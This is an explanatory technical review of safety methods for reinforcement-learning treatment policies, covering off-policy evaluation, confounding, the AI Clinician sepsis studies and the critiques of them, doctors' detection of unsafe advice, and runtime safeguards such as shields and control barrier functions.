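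Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$. If the new policy is deterministic, $\rho_t$ is zero wherever the doctor did something else, and only the model's prediction remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) acknowledges that this limits its own favourable estimate. The ratio is often unreliable too, because nobody records the probability with which a doctor chooses a dose. Evaluators must estimate it, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that errors in this estimate introduce bias. Systems that randomise deliberately, as Oralytics did with its prompts, can log the exact probabilities.

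### What the records must contain

All these estimators rely on *overlap*, which means that the records must include some instances of every action the target policy might take in a given state. Without overlap, calculating the weight involves dividing by zero, and a direct method has to extrapolate. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly. Evaluators can detect poor overlap by examining the weights.

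The estimators also assume *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm this. The table below uses invented data on 1,000 patients and a drug that raises the death rate both among severely ill patients and among the rest. Doctors mostly avoid giving the drug to severely ill patients because they think those patients would not tolerate it.

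| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mildly ill | 24 of 400 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| 500 severely ill | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 64 of 500 (12.8%) | 124 of 500 (24.8%) |

If the records omit severity, the drug appears to halve the death rate. Importance sampling gives the same wrong answer. Half of all patients received the drug, so each treated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimated death rate if everyone were treated is $2\times64/1{,}000=12.8\%$.

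If the records include severity, treated patients with mild illness get a weight of 1.25, because 80% of all patients with mild illness got the drug. Treated patients with severe illness get a weight of 5, because only 20% of all patients with severe illness got it. The estimate for treating everyone is then $(1.25\times24+5\times40)/1{,}000=23\%$. The same calculation for treating nobody gives 17%, so the drug's harm becomes visible.

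The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding as "rarely true", since doctors also act on impressions they never write down. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) deals with a more tractable problem, in which the historical records contain a factor that will be unavailable to the policy in use, so evaluators can still adjust for it.

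### Bounds for a hidden factor

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with a limit on its strength. In a common version, a hidden factor can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most $\Gamma$. The overall odds in the table are even, so a treated patient's true weight could be anywhere from $1+1/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma$. In the worst case for the drug, the treated patients who died have the largest weights, with the average weight kept at 2.

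At $\Gamma=1.5$, the death rate could be as high as 16% if everyone took the drug and as low as 20.7% if nobody did, so the drug still looks beneficial. The two figures meet at $\Gamma\approx1.94$, and beyond that the records can't show whether the drug helps. In this example, severity changes the odds of receiving the drug by a factor of 4, from even to four-to-one in favour or against, so the apparent benefit is not robust to confounding of this size. At $\Gamma=4$, the range for treating everyone is 8% to 32%, which contains the true rate of 23%.

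*Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of tipping point, although its $\Gamma$ limits a ratio of risks instead of the odds of treatment. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests deploying a policy only if the lower end of the range exceeds a threshold. Both proposals require judging how strong a hidden factor could plausibly be, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls choosing this parameter an unresolved issue.

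Long sequences make the ranges much wider. The largest possible weight for one decision is $\Gamma$ times the smallest, so over 10 decisions the ratio becomes $\Gamma^{10}$, or about 58 when $\Gamma=1.5$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model of this kind, in which $\Gamma$ limits the hidden factor's influence at each decision separately. If the factor can affect only one decision, the ratio stays at $\Gamma$ and the range is much narrower. That restriction may suit a hidden reason for starting a treatment, but it does not suit frailty, which also affects every later dose. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) models this type of factor as one hidden value that stays fixed for the whole record.

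A sensitivity check also covers only the type of error it was designed for. Rhee's stroke study used records of 44,894 Korean patients and a reward based mainly on disability after three months. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. A standard check, the E-value, suggested that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain the gain. Rhee then subtracted from the reward the outcome predicted from each patient's condition at admission. The gain fell to 0.0025, which was indistinguishable from zero.

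Rhee concludes that severity had entered the estimate through the reward, which the E-value does not account for. In theory, however, subtracting a quantity fixed at admission lowers both policies' values equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap disappeared, which suggests that the estimation itself was unreliable. The corrected reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, so severity may not explain the whole change. The original gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference that patients would notice, and the p-value does not measure the size of a gain.

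### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound beats the baseline

An estimate can be too high by chance even when both assumptions hold. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published *high-confidence policy improvement*, a method that limits this risk. The developer splits the records in two, using one part to find a promising candidate policy and the other to calculate a lower confidence bound on its performance. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this bound exceeds the current policy's performance.

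The split matters because the candidate that scores best among many has usually benefited partly from luck. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) provides a possible example. Its developers trained 200 models and chose the one with the highest lower bound on their internal test data. That model's estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 points on the same data but 0.39 on external data. Differences between the two groups of patients may account for part of the drop.

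The lower bound also depends on the method used to calculate it. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that records are independent and their values limited. For $n$ values between 0 and $b$, its 95% lower bound is $b\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$ below their average. In the earlier example of 10 decisions, a weighted survival outcome can be as large as 1,024. With 10,000 records, the bound is therefore 12.5 below the estimate, and no policy could pass because survival runs only from 0 to 1. Developers often use Student's t-test instead, which gives much tighter bounds but assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. That assumption is least reliable when a few huge weights dominate the average.

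*Baseline bootstrapping*, introduced by Laroche and colleagues in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), builds caution into the policy itself. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action and optimises only over the other actions. Suppose doctors in some state choose drug A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the records contain only four uses of C, which is below the threshold. The new policy keeps C at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B did better.

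The accompanying theorem shows that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most a small margin. A higher threshold makes the margin smaller but leaves less room for improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments. Copying the baseline also preserves its mistakes, so if drug C is dangerous, the policy still gives it to 10% of patients. A variant can reduce the use of a rare action that looks bad, but it lacks the same proof of safety.

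### Seldonian algorithms and simulated insulin doses

These methods define harm as a drop in the reward, which may not measure the harm that matters most. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define it separately. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

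Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive when that policy causes more of the specified harm than is acceptable. The user chooses $\delta$, the permitted chance of failure. If no candidate passes the safety test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the existing policy stays in place.

The team tested the idea on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a calculator recommends a dose of insulin:

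$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

The constants $CF$ and $CR$ differ from person to person, and a $CR$ that is too small leads to dangerously low blood sugar. The initial policy drew $CR$ at random between 8.5 and 11 and $CF$ between 10 and 15 each day. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges, each a quarter the size of the original. It had to find the range with the best overall glucose control while keeping the chance of choosing one that increased low blood sugar to at most 5%. Because it tested many ranges on the same data, it divided the 5% among the tests.

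Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a new policy with a month of data and always did with five months. None of its policies increased low blood sugar. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often chose policies that did, and it needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe. The Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently at about that point, so the safety test caused little delay.

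So little data was enough partly because the algorithm treated each day's settings as a single decision. A day inside a candidate range therefore had a weight of 4, not 1,024, and about a quarter of the days counted. The algorithm also used a rough model of the patient to reduce variance. Without the model, it did return some harmful policies, but at a rate well below the 5% limit. The bounds came from a t-test, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian". Time with high blood sugar often increased, because the constraint did not cover it.

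### What a confidence bound guarantees

A 5% limit means that if the whole procedure were repeated on many datasets produced in the same way, at most 5% of them would lead to the release of a policy that is worse than the baseline on the chosen measure. The measure is normally an average, so a policy can pass while harming a subgroup or causing a few severe episodes. The baseline may also be poor, as in the insulin simulation, where the initial range included settings that often caused low blood sugar.

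The guarantee also covers only one release. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the high-confidence rule repeatedly, with performance expected to rise at each update. But if each of 10 updates has a 5% chance of reducing performance, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. A frozen policy needs to pass the test only once, while an online learner would have to divide its allowed error probability among all its updates, so each would need more data to pass.

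Confidence bounds do not account for hidden confounding either. With 100 times as many patients in the same proportions as the table, the interval around 12.8% would be very narrow and would still exclude the true 23%. Agreement between estimators also does not rule out hidden confounding, because the estimators share the same assumptions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic.

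### Predictions compared with results

The most direct way to check an estimate is to run the policy and compare the results, but researchers seldom do this with patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on past records. Only three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues report that no prospective randomised trials of such policies exist for sepsis.

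Frost and colleagues made the comparison in a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients. They wanted to test the effect of grouping irregular events into fixed intervals, often of four hours, as 43 of the 50 studies had done when preparing their data. Grouping can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If a patient's glucose rises and a nurse then increases the insulin within the same interval, the prepared data can make the rise look like a result of the increase. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin changes that fell within the same interval.

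Policies trained on the original timings performed about as well as fitted Q-evaluation predicted. For policies trained on grouped data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline's, but the policies only matched the baseline or did worse. Evaluation on the same grouped data could not reveal this overestimate, because the policy and the estimate were based on the same distorted sequences. The size of the error may differ in hospitals, since the simulated gaps between decisions were random and did not depend on how ill the patient was.

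Even an accurate estimate describes only what would happen if everyone followed the policy exactly. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept a recommendation, change it, delay it or ignore it, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the policy and the clinicians' responses, a combination that does not appear in the old records. One way to study this before any patient is at risk is shadow running, in which clinicians treat patients as usual while the system records what it would have recommended. This shows how often the recommendations differ from clinicians' decisions and for which patients, but not how clinicians would respond to the advice.

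## Safety tests of the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy

Sepsis is a severe infection in which the body's response damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can damage organs, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so hospital records contain many different treatments for similar patients. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used such records to train a policy that recommends doses of both treatments.

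### How the policy learned

The training records came from a Boston teaching hospital and covered 17,083 admissions. The researchers summarised each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group became one state. There were 25 possible actions, each combining one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, each including zero.

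For each state and action, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. They used these frequencies as transition probabilities to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would recommend only treatments that doctors had used. The resulting policy is frozen and consists of a table of 750 recommended dose combinations.

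The team built 500 versions of the policy from different clusterings and random selections of the records, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units in the United States. Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

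These values correspond roughly to death rates. Records in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps, so a policy under which everybody survived would score about $100\times0.99^{14}\approx87$. The doctors' 56.9 therefore implies a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% that the test hospitals recorded. The policy's 84.5 implies a rate between 1% and 2%. Better doses of two treatments seem very unlikely to prevent nine in ten sepsis deaths, so the estimate is probably much too high.

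The evaluation method makes such an error plausible. To avoid discarding every record in which doctors departed from the policy, the team assumed that the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining 24 actions. But a single mismatch still reduces a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400, so the few patients whose doctors followed the policy throughout still dominate the estimate.

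### Published critiques and the developers' reply

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points to a chart in the original paper showing that, in most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. A high score for a learned policy is not reassuring if the evaluation method also ranks withholding treatment above treating people with sepsis.

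The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They said that the no-treatment policy's score came from the healthiest patients, a bias that Gottesman and colleagues had also found in their own sepsis data. They argued that this bias cannot explain the learned policy's score, because that policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

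The explanation is convincing, but it implies that the estimator can overrate a policy whose recommendations match the treatment of patients who would have done well anyway. It could also overrate a policy that uses more drugs, through a different kind of selection, for example if doctors who start vasopressors early also give antibiotics sooner.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours when mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg. Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than 10 hours, probably for a reason missing from the data. One case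 from a different model can't show how often the AI Clinician makes this mistake, but it shows that the method can produce it.

Another dispute concerned the reward and the four-hour steps. The reward depends only on survival, so the policy gets no direct signal that low blood pressure is bad. The four-hour steps can also hide the order of events, as in Frost and colleagues' insulin data. If a vasopressor restores a collapsed blood pressure within one step, the data for that step may show normal pressure alongside the drug, and the algorithm could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse. They defended the survival reward, arguing that treatments which improved short-term measurements in past trials had sometimes worsened survival.

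The two sides also disagreed about whether patients died less often when their doses matched the policy's recommendations. In the Boston data, patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended died nearly twice as often as those who received about the recommended amount. In the data from the other hospitals, Jeter and colleagues found no such increase, even for shortfalls of 1.2 litres. The developers attributed part of the difference to the small Boston test set of 3,417 patients. They also acknowledged that the charts averaged each patient's doses, so somebody who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The original paper presented the charts as further validation, and this averaging seriously weakens that evidence.

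In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis policies and found that a patient's recommended dose depended heavily on the random starting point used in training. They sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different starting points. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. These percentages may not apply to the AI Clinician, which used 750 groups, but its developers chose it from 500 policies that may also have recommended different treatments for the same patient.

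Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-authored both that study and a later commentary, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. The commentary concludes that learning from past records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. Komorowski and colleagues said that the AI Clinician stays within this limit, because in 513 of its 750 states more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, at most 5% had. They described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

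### Counting hazardous recommendations

The dispute did not settle how often the policy recommends something dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied the AMLAS assurance method to the AI Clinician to measure this. The team, which included three of the original developers, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

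| Hazard | Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Hazardous choice | Decision points with this condition | Doctors made this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kg a minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
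| Untreated lack of fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 (2.2%) of 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician did so at 20,079, or 6.6% fewer. The doctors' hazardous choices in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decision points may have met two definitions, or one of the figures may be a misprint. The policy did better than doctors in three of the four scenarios, and the difference for untreated lack of fluid was not statistically significant. The significance test treated decision points as independent, although one patient with untreated low blood pressure can contribute many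 of them.

Doing better than the doctors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of their "hazardous" choices were probably correct. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude people whose treatment had stopped because they were dying, but expected that some remained in the data. Doctors also sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. The records don't show how many of the 21,489 choices were justified.

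### What a reward penalty can do

Festor and colleagues tried to make the policy safer by changing its reward. They subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training records met one of the four definitions of a hazardous decision, and trained a new policy. They chose 30 points by trial and error, as a penalty large enough to change the recommendations. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous decisions, or about one in every 52. This was 12% fewer than the doctors made and about 6% fewer than the original policy made.

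A penalty leaves such choices available because the algorithm weighs it against everything else in the reward. If the new policy used the same scale as in 2018, the difference between death and survival was worth 200 points. Ignoring the discount, a single 30-point penalty then equals a change in the chance of survival of

$$\frac{30}{200}=15\text{ percentage points}$$

The policy will still choose the hazardous action if the records appear to show that it improves survival by enough to outweigh the penalty. Hidden differences between patients can create that appearance. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated mainly in people who were otherwise fairly well, so if the 750 states don't fully capture how ill a patient is, leaving it untreated will look beneficial. A larger penalty would outweigh more of these misleading comparisons, but only removing or overriding the hazardous action can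 rule it out.

The definitions also miss some choices that are nearly as bad. A decision to give any vasopressor, however small the dose, falls outside the first scenario. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues suggest may correct untreated low blood pressure. Some of those doses may have been adequate, but doses too small to help would have lowered the count of unsafe decisions just as much. The team also named hazards that the four scenarios do not cover, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure.

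Festor and colleagues concluded that the change had made the policy safer without much loss of performance. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors. They noted that these estimates depend on the reward, and that they would expect the penalties alone to lower the new policy's score. The values are also hard to interpret as survival rates. On the 2018 scale, a value of 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died, but 90-day mortality in the Boston data was 18.9%. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether retraining would increase or reduce deaths.

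### Whether doctors catch bad advice

Since the AI Clinician only advises, a doctor could still reject its remaining hazardous recommendations. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that electronic records don't capture some of the fluid that a body loses, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged, an error that a doctor might notice. But they see a dilemma in relying on such checks. Doctors can either work out the right treatment themselves, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice without knowing whether it is sound.

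*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much AI advice changes doctors' prescriptions. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses on a computer for 16 cases drawn from a set of 24 patients. They saw no advice for some cases, their peers' prescriptions for others, and an AI recommendation for the rest, either alone or with an explanation that ranked the measurements behind it by importance.

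Compared with no advice, the recommendation alone shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kg a minute. With an explanation, the shifts were 85 ml and 0.05 micrograms. Showing doctors their peers' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, but neither shift was statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, and some commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. The experiment shows that advice influences doctors, but it cannot show whether that influence improved their prescriptions, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients.

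A later experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), included deliberately unsafe advice. The researchers placed 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers wrote all 228 recommendations themselves. Of these, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, meaning they called for extreme over- or underdosing.

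Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes cases where the doctor did not stop the treatment but asked for a senior opinion. Without senior help, about 13 of the 76 unsafe treatments would have gone ahead. If every request for a senior opinion had led to a rejection, about six would have. The nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to accept one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors who had meant to stop it changed their minds.

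Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded more glances at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but the doctors did not look more at the explanations or return more often to the patient's data. Together with the 2023 results, this is a reason not to count such explanations as a safeguard.

Doctors on a real ward might catch fewer errors. The participants had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system on patients, and saw unsafe advice in a third of cases. The errors were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them easier to spot.

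Unsafe advice would be much rarer in practice than in the simulation. Suppose 2% of recommendations are unsafe, about the rate at which the retrained AI Clinician made hazardous choices, and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. Of 10,000 recommendations, 200 would be unsafe, and doctors would stop 166 of them and let 34 through. They would also stop 2,842 of the 9,800 safe recommendations, so about 94% of all rejections would be of safe advice. Doctors who learn that most of their objections were unnecessary may object less, which would let more unsafe advice through.

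### When the advice is supposed to differ

A policy can improve on doctors' decisions only if it sometimes recommends something they would not have done. It will also sometimes be wrong, and the doctor sees a disagreement in both cases. Suppose a policy and a doctor disagree about 100 patients, and the policy is right about 60 of them. A doctor who rejects all 100 recommendations prevents 40 errors but loses 60 improvements, while one who accepts them all gets both the improvements and the errors. To do better than either, the doctor needs some evidence about whether the policy is right for a particular patient.

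In their 2025 study, Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". It also limits their findings. They designed the unsafe recommendations to look inappropriate to most doctors, so the results measure how well doctors detect departures from normal practice. The experiment did not include helpful advice that looks wrong or harmful advice that looks normal.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied advice from a real model other than the AI Clinician. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions. In complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the recommendations scored no better, and possibly worse. Doctors would most like help with these cases, but the overall average did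 not show the model's weakness in them.

The team then gave 228 critical-care physicians in the United States up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, much more often than if they had always followed it (31.8%). The improvement over having no advice was not statistically significant.

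The researchers arranged the treatments in a grid by amount of fluid and vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring treatment, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further away on the grid. Some physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the case. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

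The way the system presented its advice also mattered. Other physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid, which left more of the decision to them, and they chose optimal treatments only 42.9% of the time. An incorrect warning can do harm by steering doctors away from the right treatment. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

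Even this study could not settle the dilemma, because its standard of correctness was expert opinion. A recommendation better than anything the experts would have chosen would have counted as a mistake. Finding out whether unusual advice is good requires comparing outcomes for patients treated with and without it.

### Vasopressin timing and the case for a trial

Some later research has focused on narrower decisions that would be easier to test in this way. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The policy was trained on records of 3,608 patients and evaluated on records from other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors, and would have started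 it at lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for other recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the policy would have.

A choice between starting a drug and waiting is much simpler to evaluate than a choice among 25 dose combinations, and doctors can easily see what the policy recommends. The evidence still comes from past records, so hidden differences between patients could explain some or all of the benefit. The policy also differs greatly from current practice, since it would give vasopressin to at least 56% of patients who did not receive it.

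Nagendran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still described the lack of randomised trials as a major barrier to using such systems. In October, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether these systems would improve decisions in practice.

The size of the trial would depend on how large the benefit is. If the AI Clinician could cut mortality from 16.4% to 1.4%, as its 2018 value seems to imply, about 55 patients in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more believable cut of two percentage points would take about 5,100 in each group. If doctors followed the advice only half the time and this halved the benefit, the trial would need about 21,000 in each group.

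## Blocking and correcting unsafe actions during operation

A reward penalty, like the one Festor and colleagues tried, still lets the policy choose hazardous actions. Engineers can instead check every action before it takes effect. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, while a safety guard corrects or replaces the chosen action if necessary. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that such checks do not depend on how the policy works internally, so engineers need not verify them again when the policy changes. This helps with neural networks, which are hard to verify directly, and with online learning.

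| Safeguard | What goes in | What it checks | What comes out | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Current state and recent actions | Which actions the rules permit now | A list of permitted actions | The rules cover the hazard and always leave at least one action |
| Shield | State and, if used as a guard, the proposed action | Whether the system could still obey its specification after the action, whatever happens next | A list of permitted actions, or a replacement action | The real system behaves as the shield's model allows |
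| Barrier function | State and a proposed action such as a speed | Whether the action uses up the safety margin too quickly | The nearest action that passes | The equations of motion are accurate and the machine can carry out the correction |
| Fallback controller | State and proposed action | Whether the fallback could still keep the system safe one step later | The proposed action or the fallback's action | The fallback is safe in those states and takes over in time |

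### Shields

Some actions do no immediate harm but make later harm unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield, a check that blocks unsafe actions. Engineers supply a simplified model of what the surroundings can do and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the controller can keep obeying the specification indefinitely, even if the surroundings always make the worst move the model allows. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

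One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The algorithm derived this limit from the specification and the model in less than a second.

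A shield can serve as an action mask or as a safety guard. As a guard, it also works with a frozen policy that was trained without it.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the inflow rose to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres would add 9 litres and the tank would overflow. In the published construction, the shield also permits every action once an observation contradicts the model, because the proof no longer applies. A real installation would therefore need an alarm and a fallback for that event.

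### Barrier functions

Shields of this kind suit a small set of choices, such as opening or closing a valve. For continuous actions such as steering or acceleration, engineers often use a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. The function $h(x)$ measures the safety margin in state $x$ and is zero at the edge of the safe region. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the resulting filter in this form:

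$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

Here $U$ is the set of actions the machine can carry out, and $f$ and $B$ describe how it moves. The left side of the condition is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its size, so it never falls below zero. The filter selects the permitted action closest to the policy's choice.

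Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a stopped vehicle and the policy sets its speed $v$ directly. If the distance between them is $d$, then $h=d-2$ and the condition becomes $v\le\alpha(d-2)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the car can travel at up to 10 metres per second when it is 22 metres away, but only 2 metres per second when it is 6 metres away. If the policy outputs 8 metres per second at 6 metres, the correction reduces the speed to 2 metres per second.

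The calculation assumes that the car can slow down as fast as the limit falls. At 10 metres per second, this means braking at 5 metres per second squared, which a car on ice cannot do. Engineers can include speed in $h$ so that the filter starts braking sooner, but they still need to know how well the brakes work. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) allows for outside disturbances that stay within an assumed bound. Filters can also cause a system to settle somewhere other than its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted equilibria.

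### Fallback controllers

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates it on a simulated rover. The safe controller brakes as hard as possible, so from speed $v$ the rover stops within $v^2/(2a_{\max})$. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with braking of 1.6 metres per second squared, that distance is 0.2 metres. Adding a clearance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors brings the total distance needed to 0.41 metres. Before each action, the software simulates the next tenth of a second, and the safe controller takes over if the rover would come too close to an obstacle to stop with the required clearance.

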